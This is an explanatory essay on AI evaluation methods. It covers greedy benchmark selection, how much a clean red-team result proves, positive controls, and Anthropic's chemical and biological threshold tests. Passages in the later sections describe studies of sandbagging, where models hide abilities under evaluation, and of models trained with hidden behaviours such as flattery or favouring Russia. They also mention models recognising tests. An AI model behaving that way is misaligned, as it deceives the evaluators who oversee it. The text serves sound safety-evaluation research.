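A suite of fifty benchmarks has 1,225 pairs, too many for an evaluator to examine one at a time. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses an algorithm to pick a few benchmarks based on earlier models' scores. Evaluators run a new model on only those, and a linear regression predicts its scores on the rest. The method is meant to make routine evaluation cheaper, not to detect danger, but the results show how much the choice of benchmarks depends on which quantity the algorithm maximises.

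### Greedy selection and its guarantee

The idea comes from sensor placement. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) uses correlations between temperature readings from a sensor network in a laboratory in Berkeley to work out where a handful of sensors would best predict the temperature everywhere else. Smola replaces the locations with benchmarks and the temperatures with models' scores.

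Trying every possible set soon becomes impractical. MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, has 57 subjects, and there are about 43 billion ways to choose ten of them. Both studies therefore use greedy selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever item raises the objective $F$ the most.

Greedy selection works well when $F$ is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. For any set $A$ inside a larger set $A'$, and any item $x$ outside both,

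$$F(A\cup\{x\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(A'\cup\{x\})-F(A')$$

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 what this buys. Suppose $F$ is submodular, is zero for the empty set and never falls when an item is added. Compare the greedy set with the best possible set of $k$ items. At any point, adding all $k$ of the best items would close the gap between the current value and the best value. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of those items add up to at least the whole gap, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice does at least as well as that one. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $1-1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps

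$$F(A_{\text{greedy}})\;\ge\;\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^k\right)F(A_{\text{best}})\;\ge\;\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)F(A_{\text{best}})$$

The last factor is about 63%. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general, but greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee. Smola compared it with an exhaustive search for the best three benchmarks. For one of the objectives below, greedy selection averaged at least 98.8% of the best value on each of four score tables. A high value of $F$ is useful only if $F$ is the right thing to maximise.

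### Four definitions of a good selection

Smola compares four objectives, all calculated from the correlations between benchmarks. Let $R$ be the table of correlations, $A$ the selected benchmarks and $\bar A$ the others.

Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are as a group. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, maximising entropy means maximising

$$F_{\mathrm{H}}(A)=\log\det R_{AA}$$

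The determinant of a correlation table is 1 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and it approaches 0 as any of them becomes predictable from the rest. Greedy selection on entropy therefore adds the benchmark that is hardest to predict from those already selected.

Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones:

$$F_{\mathrm{MI}}(A)=\tfrac12\log\frac{\det R_{AA}\,\det R_{\bar A\bar A}}{\det R}$$

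Krause and colleagues preferred mutual information to entropy for choosing where to place sensors. Placing sensors by entropy spreads them as far apart as possible, which puts many along the walls, where part of the area they could measure lies outside the room. Mutual information led to more central positions and better predictions.

Explained variance adds up, over all $N$ benchmarks, the share of each one's variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains:

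$$F_{\mathrm{EV}}(A)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}R^2(j\mid A)$$

Facility location is named after the problem of siting a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. It gives each benchmark credit only for its single best substitute among those selected, and counts negative correlations as zero:

$$F_{\mathrm{FL}}(A)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i\in A}\,\max(R_{ij},0)$$

Smola calls the last two coverage objectives, since they measure how well the selection stands in for every benchmark.

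Smola illustrates the difference with seven benchmarks. Three are nearly identical chemistry tests, two are other tests, one is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the last is an outlier that correlates with none of the others. We can follow the choices using some invented correlations. The chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other and 0.2 with each of the two other tests. Those two correlate at 0.2 with each other and 0.75 with their average, which correlates at 0.25 with each chemistry test.

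| Objective | First-step gain: chemistry | First-step gain: average | First-step gain: outlier | First three picks | Variance explained in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | Chemistry, outlier, one part of the average | 61% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0 | Average, chemistry, chemistry | 51% |
| Explained variance | 2.95 | 2.31 | 1 | Chemistry, average, outlier | 73% |
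| Facility location | 3.55 | 3.25 | 1 | Chemistry, average, outlier | 73% |

All seven benchmarks tie on entropy at the first step, and Smola breaks such ties by explained variance. Entropy then selects the outlier, because a chemistry score doesn't help predict it. Mutual information selects the average first, because the other benchmarks predict it so well. Its third selection is a second chemistry test, which is redundant with the first.

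With the coverage objectives, the algorithm also selects the outlier, but only at the third step. A selected benchmark counts as fully covering itself, so adding the outlier always offers a gain of 1. In a large suite, the algorithm might run out of budget before that gain was the largest available.

### Results on eleven score tables

Smola tested the objectives on eleven tables of public results, the largest with 5,452 models' scores on the MMLU subjects. Each test used about nine tenths of the models to estimate the correlations and choose benchmarks, then predicted the remaining models' scores. Smola ran fifty tests per table, holding out a different group of models each time. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average score of the models used for estimation.

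| $R^2$ with five benchmarks selected | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, individual tasks | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| MTEB, 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards merged, 114 benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
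| BenchPress, 49 benchmarks | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola compared the methods in 32 settings, using three, five or ten benchmarks from each table where possible. Facility location was significantly better than entropy and mutual information in 15 settings each, and never significantly worse than either. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six settings, but by 0.005 at most. In the first version of the paper, Smola recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when few benchmarks were selected. Smola withdrew the recommendation because entropy's first pick is an exact tie, which rounding errors had been deciding.

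Surprisingly, five randomly chosen MMLU subjects predicted scores on the rest almost as well as five carefully chosen ones, because scores across subjects mostly reflect one broad ability.

Smola gives two main reasons why the information objectives lost. Squared prediction error depends on the total variance left unexplained, while the determinants in entropy and mutual information depend on proportions, so halving a tiny uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one. Mutual information also tends to select benchmarks that are easy to predict, which may not predict much themselves. On the merged table, its usual first pick was the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks appeared to explain 95% of that score's variance, but the score alone predicted the others with an $R^2$ of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy subject.

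Selecting benchmarks by entropy can favor contaminated ones, whose questions have leaked into training data. Smola simulated contamination by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one MTEB task by a fifth of the scale. Selection by entropy then ranked that task among its first five picks in 90% of trials, because the inflated scores were harder to predict, while the coverage objectives never did. Someone choosing danger evaluations only for their unpredictability could likewise add a test because its results were corrupt.

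Predictions for newer models were less reliable than the headline numbers suggest. When Smola used facility location to choose five benchmarks based on the oldest models on the HELM Lite leaderboard, those benchmarks predicted later models' scores with an $R^2$ of 0.72. Much of that accuracy came from detecting that the later models were better overall. Measured against the later models' own average, $R^2$ was 0.37. This matters for danger evaluations, which are usually meant to show how a new model differs from others of similar strength.

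### Selection under costs

MMLU subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions, so sets of five subjects can differ widely in cost. For a fixed budget, the algorithm Smola uses divides each benchmark's gain by its cost and repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio that still fits. It then keeps either this set or the best single benchmark within the budget, whichever has the higher value. For facility location, this guarantees at least $(1-1/e)/2$, or about 32%, of the best value possible within the budget.

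A limit of 1% of MMLU's questions allows 140 questions, enough for only one subject. At that limit, selection that accounted for the number of questions in each subject gave an $R^2$ of 0.836. Random choice gave 0.707, and following the original greedy order while skipping subjects that did not fit gave 0.373. Choosing the subjects with the fewest questions first was competitive with the 0.836 method, and slightly better at limits of 2% to 5%.

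The number of questions in a benchmark can be a poor measure of the work needed to run it. On HELM Lite, this number had a correlation of only 0.14 with the amount of text that models had to process. The work probably varies even more among danger evaluations, since a written quiz might take minutes of computer time while a hands-on test might take specialists weeks.

### Danger as the target

Smola sums up the findings as "coverage, not information". The information in that comparison is the mutual information between selected and unselected benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs the information that tests give about the danger hypothesis. Smola's study did not measure that, because its score tables don't record whether a model is dangerous, so the findings don't count against choosing danger tests by the information they add.

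A benchmark that predicts none of the others can still be the most useful one when the target is danger rather than scores on the whole suite. In the seven-benchmark example, suppose the outlier correlates at 0.5 with how dangerous a model is, each chemistry test correlates at 0.3, and the other three tests don't correlate with danger. Chemistry and the average are the best pair for predicting the whole suite, but they explain only about 10% of the variance in danger, while chemistry and the outlier explain 34%.

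With danger as the only target, explained variance becomes $R^2(D\mid A)$, the share of the variance in danger that the selected tests jointly explain. If there are several dangers, an evaluator can add up their shares, weighting each by the harm that danger could do. Facility location is less suitable for a single target because it counts only the best individual test. Adding chemistry after the outlier would not raise the facility location score, although it raises the explained variance from 25% to 34%.

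For a yes-or-no danger hypothesis, the natural objective is the mutual information $I(D;A)$ between danger and the selected tests' results. The greedy step then adds the test $T$ with the largest conditional mutual information,

$$I(D;T\mid A)=H(T\mid A)-H(T\mid A,D)$$

Entropy selection uses only the first term, so a coin toss or a leaked benchmark scores higher for being unpredictable. The second term removes that advantage.

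In one check, Smola hid a group of related benchmarks from the algorithm, had it choose five others, and used those to predict the hidden group's scores. On MTEB and the merged table, the chosen benchmarks did no better than a random selection. On MTEB, they did better when Smola included the hidden group's scores among the algorithm's targets, even though it still could not select from that group. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an algorithm given only knowledge and coding benchmarks to keep the ones that predict danger.

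To use danger as the algorithm's target, evaluators need models whose danger state they already know, as they do when measuring shared errors. The danger labels must not come from the tests under consideration. If evaluators labelled models as dangerous for doing well on quizzes, the algorithm would select more quizzes.

BenchPress shows the risk of having too few labelled models. It has 83 models, and only a third of its scores are filled in. Based on the estimated correlations, five benchmarks should have given an $R^2$ of 0.756, but the actual $R^2$ was −0.085.

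Severe overlap between two tests should be fairly easy to detect, though. In the earlier example, quiz B mostly copied quiz A. Among 20 safe models that tested positive on A, about 19 would also test positive on B, compared with about six if the errors were independent. Comparing how well two tests detect danger takes more data. With ten dangerous models, a test that catches 90% would catch nine on average and a test that catches 70% would catch seven, and chance could easily hide that difference.

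### Complementary evaluations

Diminishing returns are not guaranteed even with the right target. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2005), Krause and Guestrin prove that information about a target is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, if the tests are independent once the target is fixed. The same condition lets an evaluator multiply likelihood ratios. When it holds, greedy selection gets at least 63% of the information in the best set of the same size.

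They also show how diminishing returns can fail without it. In their example, two fair coins are flipped independently, and the target is whether they land differently. Either coin alone gives no information about the target, but both together determine it. A greedy algorithm would compute zero gain from observing either coin first.

Krause and colleagues describe a less artificial case with three abstract quantities, which a quiz can illustrate. Suppose a model's quiz score is the sum of its practical skill and its fluency in the quiz's answer format, which are independent and have equal variance. Danger depends partly on skill but not on fluency. The quiz alone explains 25% of the variance in danger, and a test of answer format alone explains none. Together they explain 50%, because an evaluator can use the format score to subtract the effect of fluency from the quiz score. An evaluator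 who rejected the format test because it doesn't correlate with danger would lose half of the variance that the two tests can explain together.

Smola found many such interactions in real scores, with benchmark performance as the target. After a benchmark was selected using explained variance, 10% to 14% of the other candidates' gains grew instead of shrinking, depending on the table.

Tests that meet the independence condition can still be worth more to a decision together than the sum of their separate values. Quiz A and the hands-on test C from the first section meet the condition, and C adds slightly less information when used with A than when used alone, as the theorem requires. But C's value for the decision rises from 0.01 alone to 0.081 with A, so decision value is not submodular and the 63% guarantee does not apply to it.

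*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), also by Krause and Guestrin, proves the general point with a starker case. A hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and two independent tests each give the right answer 75% of the time. The decision-maker gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for none. After one test, the expected gain from a verdict is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so either test alone is worthless. But the two tests agree 62.5% of the time, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. The expected gain from a verdict is then 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the pair is worth 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375.

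A greedy algorithm that selected a test only when its gain exceeded its cost would select neither of these, however low their costs. In the example with A, B and C, greedy selection finds the best pair because it starts with a quiz and then adds C. But a laboratory that first removed every test that was worth less on its own than its cost of 0.02 would eliminate C before comparing any pairs.

An evaluator can avoid this by valuing tests in pairs or larger groups. Twenty candidate tests make 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five, which a computer can check quickly. Estimating how the tests' results depend on each other is harder, and the answer is only as good as those estimates.

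The diminishing returns in bits also hold only on average over the earlier tests' results. After a positive result on A, for example, C supplies about twice as much information as it does alone. A laboratory that chooses each test after seeing the last result should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining tests each time.

### New tests with no score history

A newly written test has no scores from which to calculate correlations. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, July 2026) instead selects questions based on their text. A language model converts each question, along with its correct answer or grading material, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Facility location then selects questions so that every question in the suite has an embedding similar to that of at least one chosen question.

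Yao and colleagues tried this on 61,498 questions from 35 benchmarks, using 18 leading models. With 80 questions chosen this way, they could estimate a model's overall score with an average error of 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random questions. The error for separate abilities, such as coding and mathematics, was 14.1% instead of 21.3%. Choosing the hardest questions gave an overall error of 69%. The method still relies on some scores, because Yao and colleagues used results from twelve models at a time to tune one of its settings.

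It also did better than several methods that relied on past responses. One reason may be the small number of models. A question's text stays the same whichever models answer it, but similarities based on responses can change with the models included. Yao and colleagues found this when they used item response theory to describe questions by how models answered them. For one benchmark, the similarities from different groups of models correlated at only 0.30.

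Yao and colleagues also used text to rank whole benchmarks by how much each would add to those already chosen. MMLU ranked first. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, ranked 25th because MMLU already covered similar material. The 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics competition ranked 34th, far below the 2025 edition.

Similar text is only weak evidence that two danger evaluations are redundant. A model might do well on the 2024 competition and badly on the 2025 one because the older problems were in its training data. An evaluator would discover this only by running both.

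Different text is also weak evidence that two benchmarks will have different errors. Desai and colleagues' results on scoring formats suggest that two benchmarks can share a cause of error, such as a flawed grader, without sharing any questions.

Text similarity is probably most useful for removing near-copies from a long list of candidate tests. To judge whether a new danger test would add information, an evaluator could compare it with the existing tests on features likely to cause shared errors, such as the answer format, the grader and the source of the questions. The evaluator could then check that judgment directly by running the new test on a few safe models that had raised false alarms on the existing tests.

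## How much a clean red-team result proves

Red teams attack a model with prompts designed to make it do something harmful. Often they observe no harmful behavior, and the developer reports a null result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that null results are weak evidence. A successful attack proves that a model has a capability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers did not try the right approach. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more moderately that a null result can be strong evidence or almost worthless, and that a laboratory can calculate which before it runs the test.

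### Null results and rare harms

Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful response to a share $p_1$ of prompts and an acceptable model does so for a smaller share $p_0$. If the prompts are independent trials, the likelihood ratio of seeing no harmful responses to $n$ prompts is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

The further this is below 1, the stronger the evidence of safety. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

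$$\ln\Lambda_0\approx-(np_1-np_0)$$

The two terms in the bracket are the numbers of harmful responses we would expect from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. If the harm becomes rarer and $n$ stays the same, both numbers and the gap between them shrink towards zero. The likelihood ratio then approaches 1, because we would expect a clean result from either model.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one. If the dangerous model's harm rate is 1%, it would give 5.2 harmful responses on average, and the acceptable model would give 2.6. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.073, which lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 7%. If the dangerous model's harm rate is 0.1%, the averages are 0.52 and 0.26, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 44%.

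| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Bits of evidence | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds of danger by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 3.78 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.375 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.038 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 0.004 | 460,514 |

The bits in this table are the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so each bit halves the odds of danger. They measure the strength of one result, whereas the bits in earlier sections were averages over possible results.

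The first row supports running many prompts. Evidence from independent trials adds up, so doubling the number of prompts doubles the bits of evidence. At a harm rate of 1%, 915 clean prompts divide the odds of danger by a hundred, and a laboratory can easily run that many. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

Kaur also calculates that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. Both results are evidence of safety at that rate, because a dangerous model would have given about five harmful responses. At a 0.1% harm rate, a single harmful response is evidence of danger, and it is stronger evidence (0.63 bits) than a clean result is of safety (0.38 bits).

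These comparisons are about how often a model misbehaves. If the question is whether it can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive and a clean benchmark result barely helps. This conclusion is much closer to Barnett and Thiergart's position.

### The rule of three

A clean result also puts an upper limit on the harm rate $p$, set at the rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. For $n$ attempts, setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $p\approx3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to remind surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

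Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper limit on the reaction rate was 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new agent's rate could still have been twelve times as high.

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. That is low enough to rule out a harm rate of several percent at that confidence level, but it is 57 times too high to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

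Detecting a difference between two models' harm rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur simulated a comparison between a model with a harm rate of 1% and one with a rate of 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, a standard statistical test detected the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

### Prompts from shared templates

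Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from each of a small number of templates. A model that refuses one prompt is then likely to refuse the others from the same template, so the prompts are not independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The effective number of prompts is then about 29% of the actual number, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, the evidence from a clean result falls from 3.78 bits to 1.1 bits.

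Kaur warns that this correction is an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from one template to another. With the same inputs, that model gives about 1.9 bits, the same as roughly 256 independent prompts would give. The loss is smaller than under the approximation, but it is still about half of the evidence.

The formula also shows that adding templates helps more than adding prompts per template. Twenty templates with 25 prompts each give 500 prompts, with an effective number of 147. Doubling the prompts per template raises the effective number to 169, while doubling the templates raises it to 294. The effective number can't exceed 200 with the original twenty templates, however many prompts a team writes from them.

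Testing a reworded prompt can add information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Evaluators should therefore measure how strongly results correlate within a group of similar prompts instead of assuming it.

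Sampling several responses to the same prompt can cause similar confusion. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that the published figures therefore show the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what matters to users.

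### Better procedures and more prompts

The same formula works for any way of looking for danger. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a procedure finds the danger in a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable one. Kaur's measure of per-trial discrimination is the evidence, in bits, from one null result:

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

Suppose an expert spends days attacking a model, changing tactics in response to its answers. If such campaigns succeed on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If dangerous models gave harmful responses to 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence.

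Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration and did not measure them. They may also be too favourable, since an expert who nearly always succeeds against a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would probably succeed fairly often against one with half that rate. But the 0.05% chosen for acceptable models has a limited effect on the number of prompts. Even if acceptable models never gave a harmful response, it would still take about 2,200 prompts to match the campaign.

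A procedure that succeeds on 90% of both dangerous and acceptable models provides no evidence when it fails. If it succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the better procedure. Red teams often report only their attack success rate, which cannot distinguish these cases.

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Kaur warns that counting each prompt as a trial is the easiest way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour. An independent trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

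Repeated red-team campaigns may all miss the same dangerous models. Kaur counts five failed campaigns of the 90%/10% kind as 15.85 bits, which assumes that every dangerous model has a 10% chance of escaping each time. Suppose instead that one dangerous model in ten always escapes and the others never do. The first failure still has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, but further failures add no evidence of safety. As with the software faults that Littlewood and colleagues studied, a different method may add more information than another repeat after one or two good campaigns.

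### How strong the evidence must be

The evidence a laboratory needs depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes and on how likely danger seemed beforehand. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of holding back an acceptable one, and let $O_0$ be the odds of danger before the test. Releasing the model is the better choice if the odds after the test are no higher than $1/L$, so the likelihood ratio of the null result must be no higher than

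$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

If a dangerous release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, then $\tau$ is 0.01. Under Kaur's assumptions, meeting that threshold takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

One version of the first section's example has starting odds of 1 to 9, a loss of 100 for a missed danger and a loss of 1 for safeguards. Wrongly leaving out the safeguards adds a loss of 99, while applying them unnecessarily adds a loss of 1, so $L$ is 99 and $\tau$ is one eleventh. A failed campaign with a likelihood ratio of one ninth is not quite enough to justify dropping the safeguards, because it lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%, and the safeguards are worth keeping above 1%. A second independent failure would be enough, as would about 4,800 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

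### Positive controls

All of these calculations require an estimate of $q_1$, the chance that the procedure would have found the danger. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how badly a test can underestimate a model's abilities. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of one common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

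Kaur proposes calibrating the procedure by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the danger, and recording how often it finds that danger. Clinical researchers have a similar requirement called assay sensitivity. A 1999 notice on GovInfo, a US government document site, defines it as a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report the success rate.

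The value of a null result can depend greatly on the choice of control. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a method for detecting sandbagging, in which a model under test hides how it normally behaves. The method looks for improbable answer patterns, such as unsafe responses to easy items and safe responses to hard ones. They set it to flag 10% of ordinary models, then tried it on models they had prompted to be extra cautious during evaluation.

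When models were cautious only about their weakest category of harm, the method flagged 90% of runs. These are the same rates as in Kaur's illustration, so a run with no flag provides 3.17 bits of evidence against that kind of sandbagging. When models were cautious about everything, the method flagged only 35% of runs, so a run with no flag provides 0.47 bits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch than these models, which were prompted to do so.

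Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 positive controls by training hidden behaviours into language models, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best extra tool raised this to 58%. Success rates averaged across tools also varied with how the controls were made, from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. If the investigator never wrongly accused an acceptable model, a null result would provide about 1 bit of evidence that a model is acceptable if the success rate were 51.3%, and 0.36 bits if it were 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that using only one kind of control can create false confidence.

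A laboratory also needs quite a few controls. Suppose a procedure finds the danger in all 20 controls. By the rule of three, it might still miss the danger in about 3 in 20 similar models, so it would be hard to justify dividing the odds of danger by more than about 7 after one null result. To justify the factor of 11 in the earlier example, the procedure would have to find the danger in every one of at least 32 controls. The model under test must also resemble the controls, and it may not if it recognises the test when the controls did not.

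### Success rates on acceptable models

Kaur considers $q_0$ even harder to estimate than $q_1$, because evaluators need models they know to be acceptable. In a blinded exercise reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), the auditors initially flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding abilities.

If $q_0$ is low, its exact value makes little difference to a null result. Suppose a procedure finds the danger in 90% of dangerous models and in none of 20 acceptable ones. The true $q_0$ could be anywhere from zero to 14%, but a null result would still give 3.1 to 3.3 bits of evidence for safety. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for $q_0$ when there is no good estimate, because this gives the lowest figure for that evidence.

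That advice is unsafe if the test comes back positive. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 6.5 if $q_0$ is 14%, but by 90 if $q_0$ is 1%. Assuming the higher $q_0$, which is cautious for a null result, therefore makes a positive result look less serious.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a similar medical case in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate, which also drew on expert opinion about the test. They recommend using the full range of plausible values instead of a single limit meant to be conservative.

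### Assumed harm rates and the limits of passive testing

Kaur's figures for benchmarks rest on assumed harm rates, because developers have published few measurements. Angell and colleagues show how misleading a single attempt per prompt can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word, and gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

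Kaur concludes that clean results cannot provide useful evidence of safety for very rare harms. This assumes a limit on the number of independent prompts, which Kaur sets at 100,000 for illustration. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only if the harm rate is above about one in 70,000. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers from each model, so 100,000 seems low as a limit on computing. It's more plausible as a limit on the number of prompts that really differ from each other.

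More efficient sampling could also weaken the conclusion drawn from a clean result. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a model altered to misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration. They could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

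*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for particular output words in small models. Some methods estimated the probability as exactly zero when they failed to find the rare event, and an evaluator could easily mistake such a failure for evidence of safety.

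An easier option is to count less severe behaviour. If evaluators also score partial help with a weapon as harmful, the harm rate rises and each clean prompt provides more evidence. This works only if dangerous models give partial help more often than acceptable ones do.

A clean result applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack prompts and thinks building one is a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

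## How Anthropic tests models for chemical and biological danger

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each of its new Claude models. The card describes the tests Anthropic ran before release and the conclusions it drew from them. The tests for chemical and biological danger range from multiple-choice questions to two-day exercises with teams of biologists. Comparing the cards shows which results could affect a decision and which Anthropic could have predicted.

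### The two thresholds

Anthropic tests two danger hypotheses, called CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A CB-2 model can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons, so a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists.

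Anthropic recently reworded CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among its policy changes. The threshold used to cover any model that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already give such people significant help without meeting the new definition. A test that detects significant help can therefore no longer settle whether a model meets the threshold.

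CB-1 has been Anthropic's default verdict for some time. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers ten kinds of test, after which Anthropic could not rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic training. It therefore released the model with stricter safeguards, a step it later described as precautionary. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating the newly released Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

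### The tests for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 together with Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The test suite for Mythos 5.1 omits four of the ten kinds of test from 2025, mostly question sets and short tasks, and includes a tabletop exercise and two sequence-design tasks that are not on the 2025 list.

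| Part of the suite | Main result | Could it still have changed the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | No expert rated the model's help as world-leading | Yes, on CB-2 |
| Tabletop exercise | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' | Possibly on CB-2, but a stronger result in June had not |
| Automated CB-1 tests | Above Anthropic's benchmark on three of four tasks | Hardly, because CB-1 was the default |
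| Automated CB-2 tests | Matched top human performers on one task and beat specialised software on the other | Only with a low score, which was unlikely |

Anthropic does not answer the question in the last column. The answers are inferences from how it explains its verdicts.

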